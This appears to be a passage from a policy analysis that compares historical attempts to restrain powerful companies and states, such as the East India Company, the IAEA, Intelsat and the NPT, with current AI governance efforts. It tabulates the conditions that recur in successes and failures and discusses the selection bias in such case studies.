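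| AI companies' own reforms | Staff, two attorneys general and worried outsiders | Resignations, lawsuits and bad publicity | METR at Anthropic, otherwise mostly the companies | They can drop most of their promises | Under five months after the Hugging Face attack | Two attorneys general, on some questions |
| Government control of AI companies | Legislators, regulators and the Pentagon | Fines, contracts, market access and export rules | The EU's AI Office, and courts in some disputes | Companies can withhold products, and Washington has threatened the EU | 4 months in China, over 5 years in the EU | Officials, and voters in democracies |
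| New international AI bodies | UN members, scientists and the leaders who signed the Call | Markets and chipmaking machines, which nobody has yet used | Nobody | Washington rejected international control | Under a year for the UN panel, no inspectorate yet | UN members, in discussions only |
| Treaty to halt AI development | Researchers | Chips, sanctions and force, on paper | Planned inspectors | A member could leave after giving up its chips | Not begun | The United States and China, under the draft |

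The fastest changes were mostly the easiest to reverse. AI companies paused training within weeks but can resume whenever they like. China's AI rules took four months, and no independent court or legislature helped shape them. Changes that the powerful could not easily undo usually took a decade or more. Intelsat is a partial exception, because the United States wanted an agreement and could write most of its terms.

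The last column is the most discouraging, because the people who gained a say were usually already close to power, such as a minister, a paying government or a regulator. Poorer countries got a vote each in Intelsat's assembly and some seats on the IAEA's board, but governments held those votes and seats. Foreigners who faced the danger sometimes became safer, but they gained no vote over the people causing it in any of the nine cases.

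### Conditions that recur, and failures that had them too

Some conditions appear in several of the successes. Each of them also appears in at least one failure or disappointment.

| Condition | Where change followed | Where it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The powerful needed something from their critics | The East India Company's loan in 1773 | The Company's charter renewal of 1793 |
| An outsider could detect cheating | INPO's visits to most nuclear plants | Peach Bottom before 1987, and North Korea |
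| Somebody was willing to impose a penalty | Britain's attack on Brazilian slave ships in 1850 | UN sanctions on North Korea |
| The powerful kept much of what they valued | American control of the early Intelsat | British payments to Spain under the treaty of 1817 |
| There was a date for bargaining again | Intelsat's permanent agreements | The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review in 1995 |
| A disaster had frightened people | Three Mile Island | Hiroshima, and Bhopal as regards pollution |

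A disaster seems to get people to act without determining what they do. The nuclear and chemical industries each responded to a disaster, but only the nuclear industry had outside inspectors and a regulator that could close a plant. Verification did little when nobody acted effectively on the findings, as at Peach Bottom and in North Korea.

In the strongest cases for reform, someone outside could see what the powerful were doing, could hurt them, and was willing to. Ministers held that position over the East India Company after 1784, as did the NRC over reactors and the two attorneys general over OpenAI in 2025. The EU's AI Office now has similar legal powers over AI companies, but it has not yet shown that it is willing to use the strongest ones.

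Some institutions began without such pressure because their terms suited the most powerful states. The United States shared control of Intelsat because it expected to gain, and the nuclear powers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep their weapons. Such institutions are easier to start, but their strongest members choose the terms. Other countries improved those terms when the leader's advantage was shrinking, as in Intelsat. They had much less success with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose indefinite extension removed the next renewal deadline they could have used to bargain.

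Members' ability to leave weakened nearly every arrangement. But *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* (Borzyskowski and Vabulas) finds that departures do not always destroy an organisation, and that when a regional power leaves, the remaining members may reform the organisation or the power may return. An AI body would be less likely to recover this way if the United States or China left, since either could continue frontier development without it.

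### Where reform and new institutions needed each other

Reform could work without new international institutions when one government had authority over everyone it needed to regulate, as Parliament had over the East India Company and American regulators had over reactor operators. Britain, however, needed treaties and mixed courts to enforce its ban on slave trading against foreign ships.

The new institutions depended on national law just as heavily. The mixed courts could not end Brazil's slave trade until Brazil enforced its own ban. IAEA inspectors start from national records, and even Intelsat began with an Act of Congress.

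For AI, this suggests that governments should first make their own developers report incidents and accept inspection, and then agree to check one another. A national law would be useful even if the international talks failed. But a country that regulates alone may lose business or its lead, and its companies will object on those grounds. Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause illustrates this competitive pressure. A government could reduce the problem by passing reporting and security rules now, which barely reduce a developer's lead, and by making more burdensome limits depend on rivals taking similar action.

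### What selected cases cannot prove

People who write about AI governance tend to pick famous cases with good records, often ones that others have already compared to AI. This selection can mislead even if every fact is right. Suppose governments make 100 attempts to control a dangerous technology, 60 of them with outside inspectors. Inspectors make no difference, and 20% of attempts succeed with or without them. Anyone who studied only the 20 successes would find inspectors in 12 of them, or 60%, and might conclude that inspectors helped. But 48 of the 80 failures, also 60%, had inspectors too.

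Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes the same criticism of research on NATO, which often explains the alliance's survival without looking at alliances that collapsed. Including failures such as the Baruch Plan helps, but nine cases are still far too few to separate the effects of six conditions. If each condition can be present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations (2⁶), and nine cases leave at least 55 of them unobserved. The cases also influenced one another, since people who design AI agencies have studied the IAEA. Nobody yet knows how the four AI cases will end.

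Large samples also have selection problems. The 53 treaties that Hoffman's team analysed are about 0.02% of the more than 250,000 in existence, and researchers may have preferred to study the important or controversial ones. If governments join only the treaties they already meant to obey, members will behave better than non-members even if the treaty changed nothing. Jana von Stein raised this objection to earlier work by Beth Simmons on the International Monetary Fund's rules. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract willing states and also constrain them later, when they are tempted to break their promises.

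The choice of method can also change the answer. K4D's *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties* (2021) finds that large statistical studies mostly show little or no effect from treaties, while case studies are more positive but less systematic. Case studies can follow how activists used a treaty in court, which an average across 100 countries would hide, but researchers may choose cases where they expect to find success. The conditions in the table are therefore reasonable guesses about what an AI law or agency would need. To test them properly, researchers would have to list every serious attempt to restrain a powerful company or state, including the forgotten ones, before looking at which had worked.
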